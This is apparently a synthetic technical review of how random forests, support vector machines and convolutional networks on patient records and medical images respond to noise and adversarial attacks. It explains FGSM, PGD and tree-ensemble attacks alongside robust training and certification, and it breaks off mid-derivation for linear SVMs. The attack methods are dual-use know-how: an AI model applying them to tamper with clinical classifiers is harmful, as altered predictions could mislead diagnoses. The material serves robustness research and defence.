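# Random forests, support vector machines and convolutional networks on clinical data under noise and attack

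## The three models, the two kinds of clinical data, and noise versus attack

Random forests, support vector machines and convolutional networks are classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to assign a new case to a category. In medicine the case is a patient and the category might be "sepsis within a day" or "diabetic eye disease". Some classifiers work from the figures in a patient's record, others from an X-ray, scan or photograph. Such programs are now ordinary medical products. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* counted 1,357 listings of AI-enabled devices at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), of which 57.5% interpret images or signals and 28.0% support clinical decisions or predict outcomes.

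Clinical data are never exact. Blood tests have measurement error, and scanners add noise to their images. Someone could also alter an input on purpose, after working out which alteration will change the model's answer. Both kinds of change are small, but their effects can differ enormously in size, depending on the model and the number of features in the data.

### The three classifiers

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about single fields ("is the heart rate above 100?") that ends in an answer. A random forest is many such trees, each grown on a random resample of the training patients, and its prediction is the vote or average of the trees. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorized in 2024, is a random forest. A clinician orders it like a laboratory test, and it turns up to 22 measurements into a probability of sepsis and one of four risk categories. In *The Sepsis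 ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026) compared it with six existing scores and biomarkers on 6,027 adults with suspected infection at seven US hospital sites. They compared AUCs, where the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The ImmunoScore's AUC for sepsis was 0.82, against 0.72 for the best of the six. Several of the authors work for the company that makes the test.

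A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that has the widest possible margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest training cases. Those nearest cases, called support vectors, alone determine the boundary's position. Because real classes overlap, Cortes and Vapnik introduced a "soft margin" in 1995, according to *Detecting Lung Diseases from Exhaled Aerosols*, in which a parameter C sets how heavily training penalizes cases on the wrong side. For a curved boundary, the SVM uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for a larger γ. *Application of support vector machine modeling for prediction of common diseases* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2010) used SVMs to detect diabetes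 and pre-diabetes in a US national health survey from fields such as age, family history, weight and waist circumference. Much of the later work has stayed in research. *Support Vector Machine Models for Cancer Detection and Related Clinical Applications*, a systematic review, found 75 eligible studies, of which 60 reported only internal validation.

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the pixels of an image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The next layer does the same to those responses, so early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger structures. A final layer turns the result into a score for each class. The best-known clinical use is reading retinal photographs. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that a Google team trained a CNN on more than 128,000 graded images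 in 2016 and measured a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93% for diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer. In April 2018 the FDA cleared IDx-DR, the first AI device to detect the disease autonomously. In a trial of 900 participants at ten primary-care sites, it had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

### Patient records and images

Here, a patient record is one row of a table, with a few tens of named fields describing one person. The ImmunoScore requires twelve fields: systolic and diastolic blood pressure, temperature, respiratory rate, heart rate, oxygen saturation, white cell and platelet counts, blood urea nitrogen, creatinine, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein. Ten others, including age, lactate and sodium, are optional. Each field has its own unit and normal range. A change of one unit is trivial for a platelet count but serious for a creatinine level in mg/dL,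 so defining a "small change to the record" requires a common scale. This is usually done by subtracting each field's average and dividing by its standard deviation. An SVM generally needs this step because its kernel adds up differences across fields, but a forest doesn't because each split uses only one field.

Other fields are categorical. *A Practical Machine Learning Model for Predicting Neoadjuvant Response* uses an SVM with a Gaussian kernel to predict how breast cancers respond to treatment given before surgery. Its data include hormone receptor status, coded 0 or 1, and the histological type of the tumour. Fields like these can't change by a small amount such as 0.01, only from one category to another.

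An image has far more features than a tabular record. A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CNNs, has 50,176, about 1,700 times as many as a record with 30 fields. Each feature is the brightness of one pixel, and all are on the same scale, often 0 to 255. One pixel carries almost no information, and a shift of one brightness level in every pixel is invisible. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, point out that in medical images the regions that decide a diagnosis often cover only a few pixels, and that intensity distributions differ between MRI, CT, X-ray and ultrasound.

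Some clinical tables fall between records and images. Gene-expression data have a row of named numbers for each patient, like a record, but can have thousands of columns. When an argument depends on the number of features, such a table may behave more like an image than a set of vital signs.

### Noise in clinical data

Noise is a random change to an input or label, made without intent to mislead the model. In patient records it comes from laboratory assays, blood pressure cuffs of the wrong size, mistyped digits and wrong diagnosis codes. *Development of a machine learning-based risk prediction model for early-stage pneumoconiosis* describes moderate measurement noise as inherent in laboratory assays. Assay error is typically small and affects many fields at once, while a miscoded diagnosis is rare but replaces one value entirely. A model may handle one well and the other badly, and adding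 Gaussian noise to every column tests only how it handles assay error.

Noise in images comes from detector grain, blur from patient movement, and lossy compression when a hospital stores the file. Differences between scanners are a borderline case. A new CT protocol with a different radiation dose or reconstruction method alters every image in the same direction, so its effect does not average out over patients as random grain does. Researchers usually treat such changes separately, as "domain shift".

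Labels can be noisy as well. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, give several clinical examples: a data set that uses the recorded treatment in place of a diagnosis, experts who disagree over the same image, and software that makes mistakes when extracting labels from reports. Noise in the training labels affects the model itself and therefore its predictions for all later patients, whereas noise in one patient's input affects only that patient's prediction.

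### Attacks, budgets and ways of measuring them

An adversarial attack is a change to an input, computed to make the model give a wrong answer. Dong and colleagues write the altered input as x̂ = x + δ, where x is the original input with correct label y, and δ is the change. It counts as an adversarial example if the model no longer outputs y and the distance between x and x̂ is at most ε.

This definition assumes that the correct label is still y after the change. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions in use: the prediction changes, the prediction is wrong for the altered input, or the prediction is wrong for the original one. For an accurate classifier and a tiny change to a picture the three nearly coincide. In a patient record they can come apart, since a creatinine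 level raised far enough describes a patient who really does have kidney failure. (Which changes to a record are realistic is a question for the comparison on patient records.)

The limit ε is the attacker's budget, and it is measured with a norm, a rule for the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one feature. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of squares. If an attacker moves every one of d features by ε, the L-infinity size is ε and the L2 size is ε√d. For a 224 by 224 image on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by one brightness level is an L-infinity change of 0.004 and an L2 change of 0.88. Confusing the two norms here would misjudge the size of the attack by a factor of 224. The meaning of a budget also depends on the scale of the data. A budget of 0.1 is a tenth of the full range if pixels run from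 0 to 1, and a tenth of a standard deviation if the fields are standardized.

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is the share that stay correct under a stated attack and budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an extreme example, in which logistic regression, a linear classifier, had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its clean accuracy was 98.4%, but its robust accuracy was 1% under an attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. Robust accuracy measured in an experiment is generally an upper limit, because a better attack within the same budget could lower it.

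What the attacker knows matters too:

- A white-box attack uses the model's internals: its weights, and the gradients that follow from them.
- A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, which the attacker obtains by submitting inputs.
- A transfer attack is computed on another model, often one the attacker trained on similar data, and then reused on the target.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a hardened network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. Newer networks do better, but the ordering is as expected, since an attacker with less information should do less damage.

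### FGSM and PGD

Two attacks common in the literature use the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model with parameters θ gives less support to the correct label y for input x. After training has adjusted θ to lower the loss, the attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

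The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε then moves every feature by the full budget, up where an increase raises the loss and down where a decrease does. For a linear model such as logistic regression, this is exactly the worst change within an L-infinity budget. For a network it is an approximation, because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x.

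Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The attacker starts at the original input or at a random point close to it. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current point xₜ and moves each feature by a small amount α. With an L-infinity budget, the projection Π then moves any feature that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the edge of the permitted range. In practice, the attacker also clips pixels to valid brightness values. FGSM is the case of a single step of length ε.

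Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD misses points with much higher loss. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of five images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at distinct points but with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. Isolated points with higher loss may still exist that PGD does not find.

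Both formulas need a useful gradient. A CNN has one, and so does an SVM with a linear or Gaussian kernel. A random forest's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps where a field crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM cannot use it. This does not make a forest safe, since a model can appear robust only because its gradients are absent or useless to the attacker, while misleading inputs still exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. They address it in testing with an adaptive attack, which is designed against the whole system, including its defence.

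The most common defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as finding the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the training cases, where each case's loss is the highest that an attacker can cause within the budget.

### Why a chosen change does more than a random one

A small calculation shows where the gap between noise and attack comes from. It uses a model that computes a linear score, s = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, from d features on a common scale and predicts disease when the score exceeds a threshold. The weights are all equal and the weight vector has length 1, so each weight is 1/√d.

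Suppose first that noise moves every feature up or down by ε, independently and with equal probability. Each feature then adds +ε/√d or −ε/√d to the score, and most of these contributions cancel. The variance of their sum is d · (ε²/d) = ε², so the score typically shifts by about ε, however many features there are.

An attacker can also move every feature by ε, but always in the direction that raises the score. The contributions then all add up instead of cancelling, so the score shifts by d · (ε/√d) = ε√d. The attacker's change has the same L-infinity and L2 size as the random one, but it shifts the score √d times as much.

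| | Record, 30 fields | Image, 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from noise, ε = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shift from attack, ε = 0.01 | 0.055 | 2.24 |
| Ratio (√d) | 5.5 | 224 |
| Budget an attacker needs to move the score by 1 | 0.18 | 0.0045 |

If a patient's score lies 1 below the threshold and ε is 0.01, random noise will almost never change the prediction for either the image or the record. An attacker can easily change it for the image but can't for the record. Tests with random noise can therefore make an image classifier look much safer than it is.

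Goodfellow and colleagues made essentially this argument, and one of their control experiments supports it for a neural network on handwritten digits. After ordinary training, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at a budget of 0.25. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random noise of plus or minus ε on each pixel, and 90.4% after training with uniform noise between −ε and ε. Training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. The effect of random noise averages to zero against any fixed set of weights, so the noisy training images rarely included the kind that would have made the network more resistant to attack.

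*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the factor √d for linear classifiers, which withstand random uniform noise √d times larger than the smallest adversarial change, up to a constant. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to attackers who can choose the worst change only within a random subspace of m dimensions. Such an attacker needs a change √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker's. With 1% of the dimensions, the change must be 10 times as long, which in an image may still be too small to see.

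### How far the linear example carries

The example assumes a linear score, and among linear scores, equal weights favor the attacker most. With unequal weights, noise shifts the score by about ε times the L2 length of the weight vector, and the attack shifts it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The ratio of the attack's shift to the noise's is between 1 and √d. If a 30-field model gives equal weight to three laboratory values and none to the rest, the ratio is √3, or about 1.7, compared with 5.5 when all 30 fields have equal weight.

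The last row of the table also assumes that patients are equally far from the threshold in both kinds of data. If every pixel carries a little evidence of disease, the gap between the scores of healthy and sick patients also grows with √d, so a larger image doesn't make the attack easier. But the ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's effect is still √d. The calculation is therefore a better guide to how misleading a noise test will be than to how easy an attack is.

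Fawzi and colleagues show that the √d rule also holds for curved boundaries if the boundary is smooth and bends little near the patient. The condition gets stricter as d grows. They found that their estimates fitted several image networks well. A Gaussian-kernel SVM has a smooth boundary, but it may bend a great deal, depending on γ, so the rule may not apply. A forest's boundary consists of flat steps with sharp corners, so the theorem does not cover it.

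The evidence for neural networks is mixed. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the first-order vulnerability of many standard architectures grows with the square root of the input dimension, but the proof only concerns networks at initialization. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a trained network is close to linear between an input and its FGSM counterpart, and found instead that the network was more nonlinear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The linearity that FGSM's inventors proposed therefore probably does not fully explain why the attack works.

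Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of resolution more directly by shrinking high-resolution images step by step, which reduced the number of pixels but kept the content the same. They attacked a range of architectures under the L2 norm and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as resolution rose. But the images in each class also occupied a smaller and smaller part of the space, which violates an assumption behind most of the theories that predict this effect. They leave open whether the cause lies in geometry and the data or in the architecture of the networks. For the three clinical models, √d is therefore a first guess that is reasonable for a linear SVM, uncertain for a CNN, and weak for a random forest.

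### What healthcare researchers have tested

The medical literature covers this ground unevenly. Balendran and colleagues searched three databases in March 2023 for healthcare studies that addressed some form of robustness, and included 274 records. They sorted what they found into eight concepts:

- accidental changes to the input, such as measurement noise or blur (input perturbations)
- values that are absent from the input (missing data)
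- wrong or uncertain labels in the training set (label noise)
- classes of very unequal size
- the choice of features, and how reliably software derives them from the raw data
- the developers' decisions in setting up and training the model
- use on new populations, hospitals or equipment (domain shift)
- deliberate attacks on the input

The percentages are shares of 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and concept, so one study can count several times. Deep learning accounts for 51.1% of the combinations, non-deep machine learning, which includes random forests and SVMs, for 25.5%, and linear regression models for 12.2%. Images are the input in 31.7% and clinical data in 15.6%. Input perturbations are the most common concept, at 27%.

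Adversarial attacks appear only among the deep models, where they make up 15% of the combinations, and about 90% of that work concerns images. No included study attacked a forest or an SVM, so there is no evidence here that these models resist attack. The reviewers attribute this gap to the nature of the attacks, which aim to alter an image without a human noticing and have no obvious equivalent in tabular data. The way the reviewers selected studies may also have contributed, since they excluded papers that only proposed a new attack and searched mainly for the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation".

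This comparison of the three models covers input perturbations, label noise and adversarial attacks. It leaves out the other five concepts, including missing data and domain shift, which a hospital would have to check separately before relying on any of these models. Evidence on how attacks affect random forests and SVMs has to come from individual experiments, most of which test only some of the models, on one kind of data.

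## How a random forest responds to noise and attack

Each tree in a random forest compares one field at a time with a threshold, so most small changes to a record don't affect the forest's output, but a few change it abruptly. How often noise produces a change that does this, and how easily an attacker can find one, depends on where the thresholds lie and how many trees share them.

### From thresholds to a vote

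*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard way to grow a forest. For each tree, the training program draws a random sample of the training cases and looks for the question that best separates the two classes, such as "is glucose above 126?". The program sorts the cases by one field at a time and tries a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbours. It commonly scores each split by how much the split reduces Gini impurity, the probability that two random draws from a group have different labels. This probability is 0.5 for a group that is half sick and half healthy, and 0 for a group with only one label. The program keeps the best split and repeats the search in each of the two new groups, until splitting no longer helps or the tree reaches a maximum depth. Each final group, called a leaf, holds a prediction.

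At every split, the program considers only a random selection of the fields, which makes the trees differ more than resampling alone would. If each tree outputs 0 or 1, the average output is above one half exactly when most trees output 1.

Each leaf of a tree covers a box in the space of input values. If the path to a leaf runs through "glucose above 126" and "BMI at most 30", every patient who meets both conditions gets the same answer from that tree. A patient lies in one box per tree, and the forest's output is constant where all those boxes overlap. Suppose a patient's glucose is 124 and the nearest glucose thresholds in the whole forest are 121 and 126. Any glucose value between the two gives the same output, as long as the other fields stay the same. Just above 126, the trees that split there switch to another leaf and the output jumps. In a forest of 200 trees, one tree can move the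 average by at most 0.005, so the label changes only when enough trees switch.

### Three trees and one patient

A forest of three trees with one split each is enough to show how noise and attack differ. One tree predicts diabetes if glucose is above 126 mg/dL, another if BMI is above 30, and the third if age is above 50. A patient with glucose 129, BMI 31 and age 61 gets three votes for diabetes, and the prediction changes only if at least two of them flip.

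Suppose the measurements have independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 5 on glucose and 0.5 on BMI, while age is exact. Glucose has to fall by 3, or 0.6 standard deviations, which happens in 27.4% of draws. BMI has to fall by 1, or two standard deviations, which happens in 2.3%. Both happen in 0.274 × 0.023, or about 0.6%, of draws, so noise often flips one vote but hardly ever flips the majority.

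An attacker who knows the thresholds lowers the patient's glucose by 3 to 126 and BMI by 1 to 30. Neither value is then above its threshold, so the majority flips every time. About 11% of the random draws are at least as large as this change, measured by Euclidean length in noise standard deviations, but most of them go in a direction that doesn't flip the majority. Unlike in the linear example, where the attacker gained by making many small contributions add up, the gain here comes from making both values low enough at once, which rarely happens by chance.

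The 0.6% depends on this patient's distance from the thresholds. With glucose 127 and BMI 30.2, the same noise would flip the majority in about one draw in seven. It also depends on the trees using different fields. If all three split on glucose instead, at 124, 126 and 128, the first patient's majority would flip whenever glucose fell to 126 or below, in 27% of draws. Real forests lie somewhere between these cases, because a strongly predictive field appears in many trees, and noise in that field moves their votes together. (Noise in the training images or labels is a separate problem, for the comparison on medical images.)

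Voting can also help against an attacker, since a single tree is easy to fool. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) tested small decision trees one at a time against an attacker who could flip one yes-or-no field in each record. Accuracy fell by at least 60% for every tree but one, on three data sets about credit and criminal justice. To fool a forest, the attacker has to change the votes of enough trees to change the majority, although flipping one field may still be enough if most trees rely on it.

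### Attacks that work without a gradient

A forest's gradient is zero inside every box, so FGSM returns the record unchanged. Robust accuracy measured with FGSM alone would therefore equal clean accuracy at every budget, an example of gradient masking.

A random forest can be tested with a transfer attack, which uses inputs altered to fool a different model. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) ran FGSM and PGD on a CNN and gave the altered inputs to a random forest. This can work if models trained on similar data divide up the input space in similar ways. It is a realistic test of an attacker who can't inspect the forest. But the CNN's gradients carry no direct information about the forest's thresholds, so a forest that withstands the transferred inputs may still fail against an attack aimed at it.

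The strongest attack searches the forest's trees. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the variables represent the nodes of the trees, and the objective is the distance from the original record. The constraints require a consistent path through every tree and a wrong final answer. A solver returns the smallest change that causes an error, or proves that none exists. No attack can succeed with a smaller change under the same norm, so the result depends on the forest and not on the attacker's skill.

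The three-tree forest is small enough to solve by hand. To put the fields on a common scale, we can assume standard deviations across patients of 30 for glucose, 7 for BMI and 12 for age. Flipping a tree's vote then takes a change of 0.10 standard deviations in glucose, 0.14 in BMI or 0.92 in age. Four of the eight combinations of leaves have a majority against diabetes. The smallest change that reaches one of them flips the glucose and BMI votes and has an L-infinity size of 0.14. The other three combinations all require a change of 0.92 standard deviations in age.

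Larger forests have too many combinations of leaves to list. A forest of 100 trees with 100 leaves each has up to 100¹⁰⁰, although most are impossible because their boxes don't overlap. The general problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method grows very rapidly with the size of the forest in the worst case. According to Chen and colleagues, the exact attack takes up to an hour for one example.

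The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) gains speed by giving up the guarantee of finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification. It starts from a record that the forest already classifies wrongly. It then examines the neighbouring combinations of leaves, in which exactly one tree reaches a different leaf, and moves to the one closest to the original patient that is still misclassified. It repeats this until no misclassified neighbour is closer.

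Suppose an attacker of the three-tree forest starts from glucose 120, BMI 29 and age 45, where all three trees vote against diabetes. Restoring the age vote cuts the distance from 0.92 to 0.14 and still leaves a majority of two against. Restoring another vote would give the correct answer, so the search stops, here at the minimum distance. A search from glucose 120, BMI 31 and age 45 would stop before reaching that minimum. Only the glucose and age trees vote against diabetes at that point, so restoring either vote gives the correct answer, and flipping the BMI vote brings the record no closer. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by using 20 random starting points and occasional random jumps.

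### How small the changes are

Zhang and colleagues rescaled every feature to between 0 and 1, then ran the exact attack, their own search and an older attack called Cube on ordinary random forests. Cube needs only the model's outputs. It changes a few randomly chosen features at a time, each by the full budget, and keeps a change if it moves the score towards the wrong answer. The last three columns show the average smallest L-infinity change that each attack found over 100 test cases, on five of the nine data sets.

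| Data set | Features | Trees (maximum depth) | Exact attack | Leaf search | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 (6) | 0.332 | 0.340 | 0.797 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 25 (8) | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.159 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 784 | 400 (8) | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| MNIST, 2s against 6s | 784 | 1,000 (4) | 0.121 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 300 (8) | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

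On the ten-digit images, a change of 0.009 is about two brightness levels out of 255, too small to notice. The diabetes figure, 0.103, is less alarming. If glucose ranged from 50 to 200 mg/dL in the data, this would be a change of about 15 mg/dL, three times the noise in the three-tree example, and the attacker may also need to change other fields by up to a tenth of their range. Whether a clinician would notice depends on the fields. Both figures are averages, so some patients' predictions change with much less.

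The number of features is evidently a poor guide to how robust a forest is. In the first three rows, forests are robust on records and fragile on images, but the last two rows break this pattern. The forest that separates 2s from 6s uses as many pixels as the ten-digit forest, but it withstands changes 13 times as large, slightly larger than the diabetes forest does. The HIGGS forest is the most fragile of the five, although its data have only 28 features, about as many as a patient record.

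Tree depth may explain part of the difference, since a deeper tree divides the input space into smaller boxes. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) varied the depth and number of trees on several non-clinical data sets. On the larger or more complex ones, forests of deeper trees tended to fail at smaller changes to the input. Adding trees made little difference once there were enough. The two forests trained on digits have depths of 4 and 8 and fit this pattern, but they also differ in the number of classes.

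Random forests can differ in robustness even on the same data set. Chen and colleagues ran the exact attack on an ordinary breast-cancer forest with 20 trees and got an average of 0.238. Zhang and colleagues' forest had four trees, and its average was 0.332.

### A weak attack makes a forest look strong

On the breast-cancer forest, Cube's average of 0.797 is 2.4 times the true minimum, so testing with Cube alone would make the forest look more than twice as robust as it is. Cube overestimates by about half on the diabetes forest but by only 12% on the 2s and 6s, so no single correction factor would fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that Cube can be unreliable on the breast-cancer data. Their leaf search stays within 17% of the minimum on all nine data sets and is much faster than the exact attack, taking 0.056 seconds per digit on the ten-digit forest compared with 21.4 seconds.

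Recent work on security data shows the same problem on a larger scale. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested random forests and XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, which are trees grown in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They used three attacks that need only the model's outputs:

- ZOO nudges one feature at a time by a tiny amount and estimates a gradient from the change in the loss.
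- HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label, and looks for the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a correctly and a wrongly classified input.
- Square Attack makes random changes to blocks of features and keeps those that raise the loss.

Their measure is the accuracy averaged over L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

| | Forest, network traffic | Forest, phishing | Boosted trees, phishing |
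|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.981 |
| ZOO | 0.806 | 0.915 | 0.980 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.844 | 0.805 | 0.653 |
| Square Attack | 0.184 | 0.793 | 0.362 |

ZOO has almost no effect on the boosted trees because a tiny change to an input rarely moves it out of the region where the prediction is constant, so the estimated gradient is close to zero. Running ten times as many steps did not make the attack more effective. ZOO works somewhat better on the forests, which Rajhans and Khawarev attribute to the smoother boundary that comes from averaging. On the network traffic, the forest appears robust under ZOO and HopSkipJump, but its accuracy is close to zero under Square Attack once the budget exceeds 0.167 standard deviations.

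The exact values call for caution because each is from a single run, with 300 test cases for two of the attacks and 120 for HopSkipJump, and the attacks did not get equal numbers of queries. Some of the altered records also describe traffic that could not exist. But a gap of more than 0.6 between attacks on the same forest is much too large to be sampling error. The results don't directly measure the robustness of clinical forests, which have other fields and thresholds, but they are a reason to distrust any claim of a forest's robustness that relies on one query-based attack.

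### Choosing splits that are hard to cross

Ordinary training ignores how close patients' values are to a threshold. If a glucose threshold of 126 separates the training cases perfectly, the Gini criterion gives it the same score whether the nearest patients are at 125 and 127 or at 100 and 150. Robust split selection takes this distance into account.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with six training cases. The ordinary threshold classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can push one case across it from each side, leaving four of the six (67%) correct. Another threshold lies in a wider gap between cases. It misclassifies one case even without an attack, but the attacker cannot push any case across it within the budget, so its accuracy stays at 83%.

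For a real tree, their program first finds the cases close enough to a candidate threshold to cross it within the budget. With n such cases there are 2ⁿ ways to place them on the two sides, too many to check, so the program takes them one by one and assigns each to the side that makes the split worse. It scores the split on this near-worst arrangement and chooses the threshold with the best score. The budget can differ by field and by direction, which would suit a record where a diagnosis code is easy to add but hard to remove.

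On the breast-cancer records, this training raised the average smallest change under the exact attack from 0.238 to 0.387 on the 0-to-1 scale. Clean accuracy fell from 99.27% to 98.54%, or one more mistake in 137 test cases. The added robustness is worth that loss, but the splits may not account for the whole improvement, because the robust forest also had 80 trees instead of 20.

In the same experiments, the results on ijcnn1 show how a gain in robustness can mislead. On this engine-misfire data set, in which about 90% of cases are negative, the average smallest change rose almost fourfold, from 0.028 to 0.111, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 92.3%. But the robust forest rarely predicted the positive class. Its accuracy and false positive rate imply that it found only about 19% of the positive cases, compared with about 92% for the ordinary forest. It would be useless as a screening test,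 even though its robustness and accuracy figures look respectable. A forest that classified every patient as healthy would be perfectly robust, so a clinical test of robust training has to report sensitivity as well as accuracy.

Gerlach and colleagues warn of the same effect in their 2025 comparison of robust training methods. For each of six data sets, none of them clinical, they chose an L-infinity budget meant to overturn about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct answers and calculated the robust accuracy exactly. One of the methods, GROOT, chooses robust splits efficiently. On Ionosphere, a small set of radar measurements, the ordinary forest had a clean accuracy of 0.92 and a robust accuracy of 0.83. The GROOT forest scored higher on both, with 0.94 and 0.92.

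On a card-fraud data set, both forests had an accuracy of 0.77 before the attack. The ordinary forest's accuracy fell to 0.10 under attack, while the GROOT forest's fell only to 0.76. The ordinary forest lost far more than the intended 10%, perhaps because it was tuned differently from the forests used to set the attack budget. On other data sets, including one on credit risk, the ordinary forest was about as robust as the GROOT forest.

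Training on attacked or noisy records is less dependable. Rajhans and Khawarev added Square Attack examples to the training data, which raised the network-traffic forest's average accuracy under that attack from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy at the full budget of 0.3 standard deviations was still only 0.07. The same training made the phishing forest slightly worse. Gerlach and colleagues trained with random noise, which raised robust accuracy on Ionosphere from 0.83 to 0.88 but lowered it on the credit data from 0.70 to 0.50.

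### Proving that an answer cannot change

An attack can show that a forest is vulnerable but cannot prove that it is robust. A certificate proves that no change within the attacker's budget can alter the prediction, and it is simple to calculate when each tree has a single split. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses the fact that an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change each feature independently. Its method finds the worst value of each feature separately, adds up the results and checks whether the total still favours the correct class.

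In the three-tree forest, a vote for diabetes counts as +1 and a vote against as −1. With a budget of 0.12 standard deviations, an attacker can flip the glucose vote but not the other two. The worst total is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, which is positive, so the prediction is certified to hold. With a budget of 0.15, the attacker can also flip the BMI vote, so the worst total is −1 and the certificate fails. A valid certificate also covers noise that shifts no field by more than the budget.

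Trees with several splits can't be separated by feature in this way. Andriushchenko and Hein instead find the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree and add up the values of those leaves. The total may be too pessimistic, because one tree's worst leaf might require a higher glucose value and another's a lower one. A positive total still proves that the attacker can't change the prediction, but a negative total doesn't prove that the attacker can. The same method works for a random forest, because its output is also a sum over trees, apart from a constant factor.

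They trained boosted trees to do well on this bound, and reported a robust test error of 12.5% on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Ordinary forests fail on the same digits at an average change of 0.009. Natural images were much harder, with a robust error of 74.7% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues had an error of 54% at that budget, although that figure comes from attacks and is not a proven limit.

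Forests of moderate size can be verified exactly on every test case. Gerlach and colleagues verified whole test sets in between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the data. Random forests typically took about ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees, and the time grew steeply with depth and the number of trees. The forests with robust splits took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. This delay is a nuisance for a developer who has to compare hundreds of settings, but it matters little for a finished clinical model.

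## How a support vector machine responds to noise and attack

An SVM's score changes gradually as a patient's values change, whereas a forest's output jumps at its thresholds. For a linear SVM, a short formula gives the smallest change that flips a prediction. For an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, there is only a lower limit on the size of that change. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2016 about how well Gaussian-kernel SVMs withstand attack.

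### The smallest change for a linear SVM

A linear SVM computes the score f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and predicts disease if the score is positive. A change δ to the record moves the score by w·δ. Among all changes of the same Euclidean length, the one parallel to w moves the score most, by its length times ‖w‖₂, the L2 norm of the weights. To bring the score to zero, the attacker therefore needs a change of L2 length

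|f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

An L-infinity attack shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm ‖w‖₁. The smallest sufficient ε is

|f(x)| / ‖w‖₁

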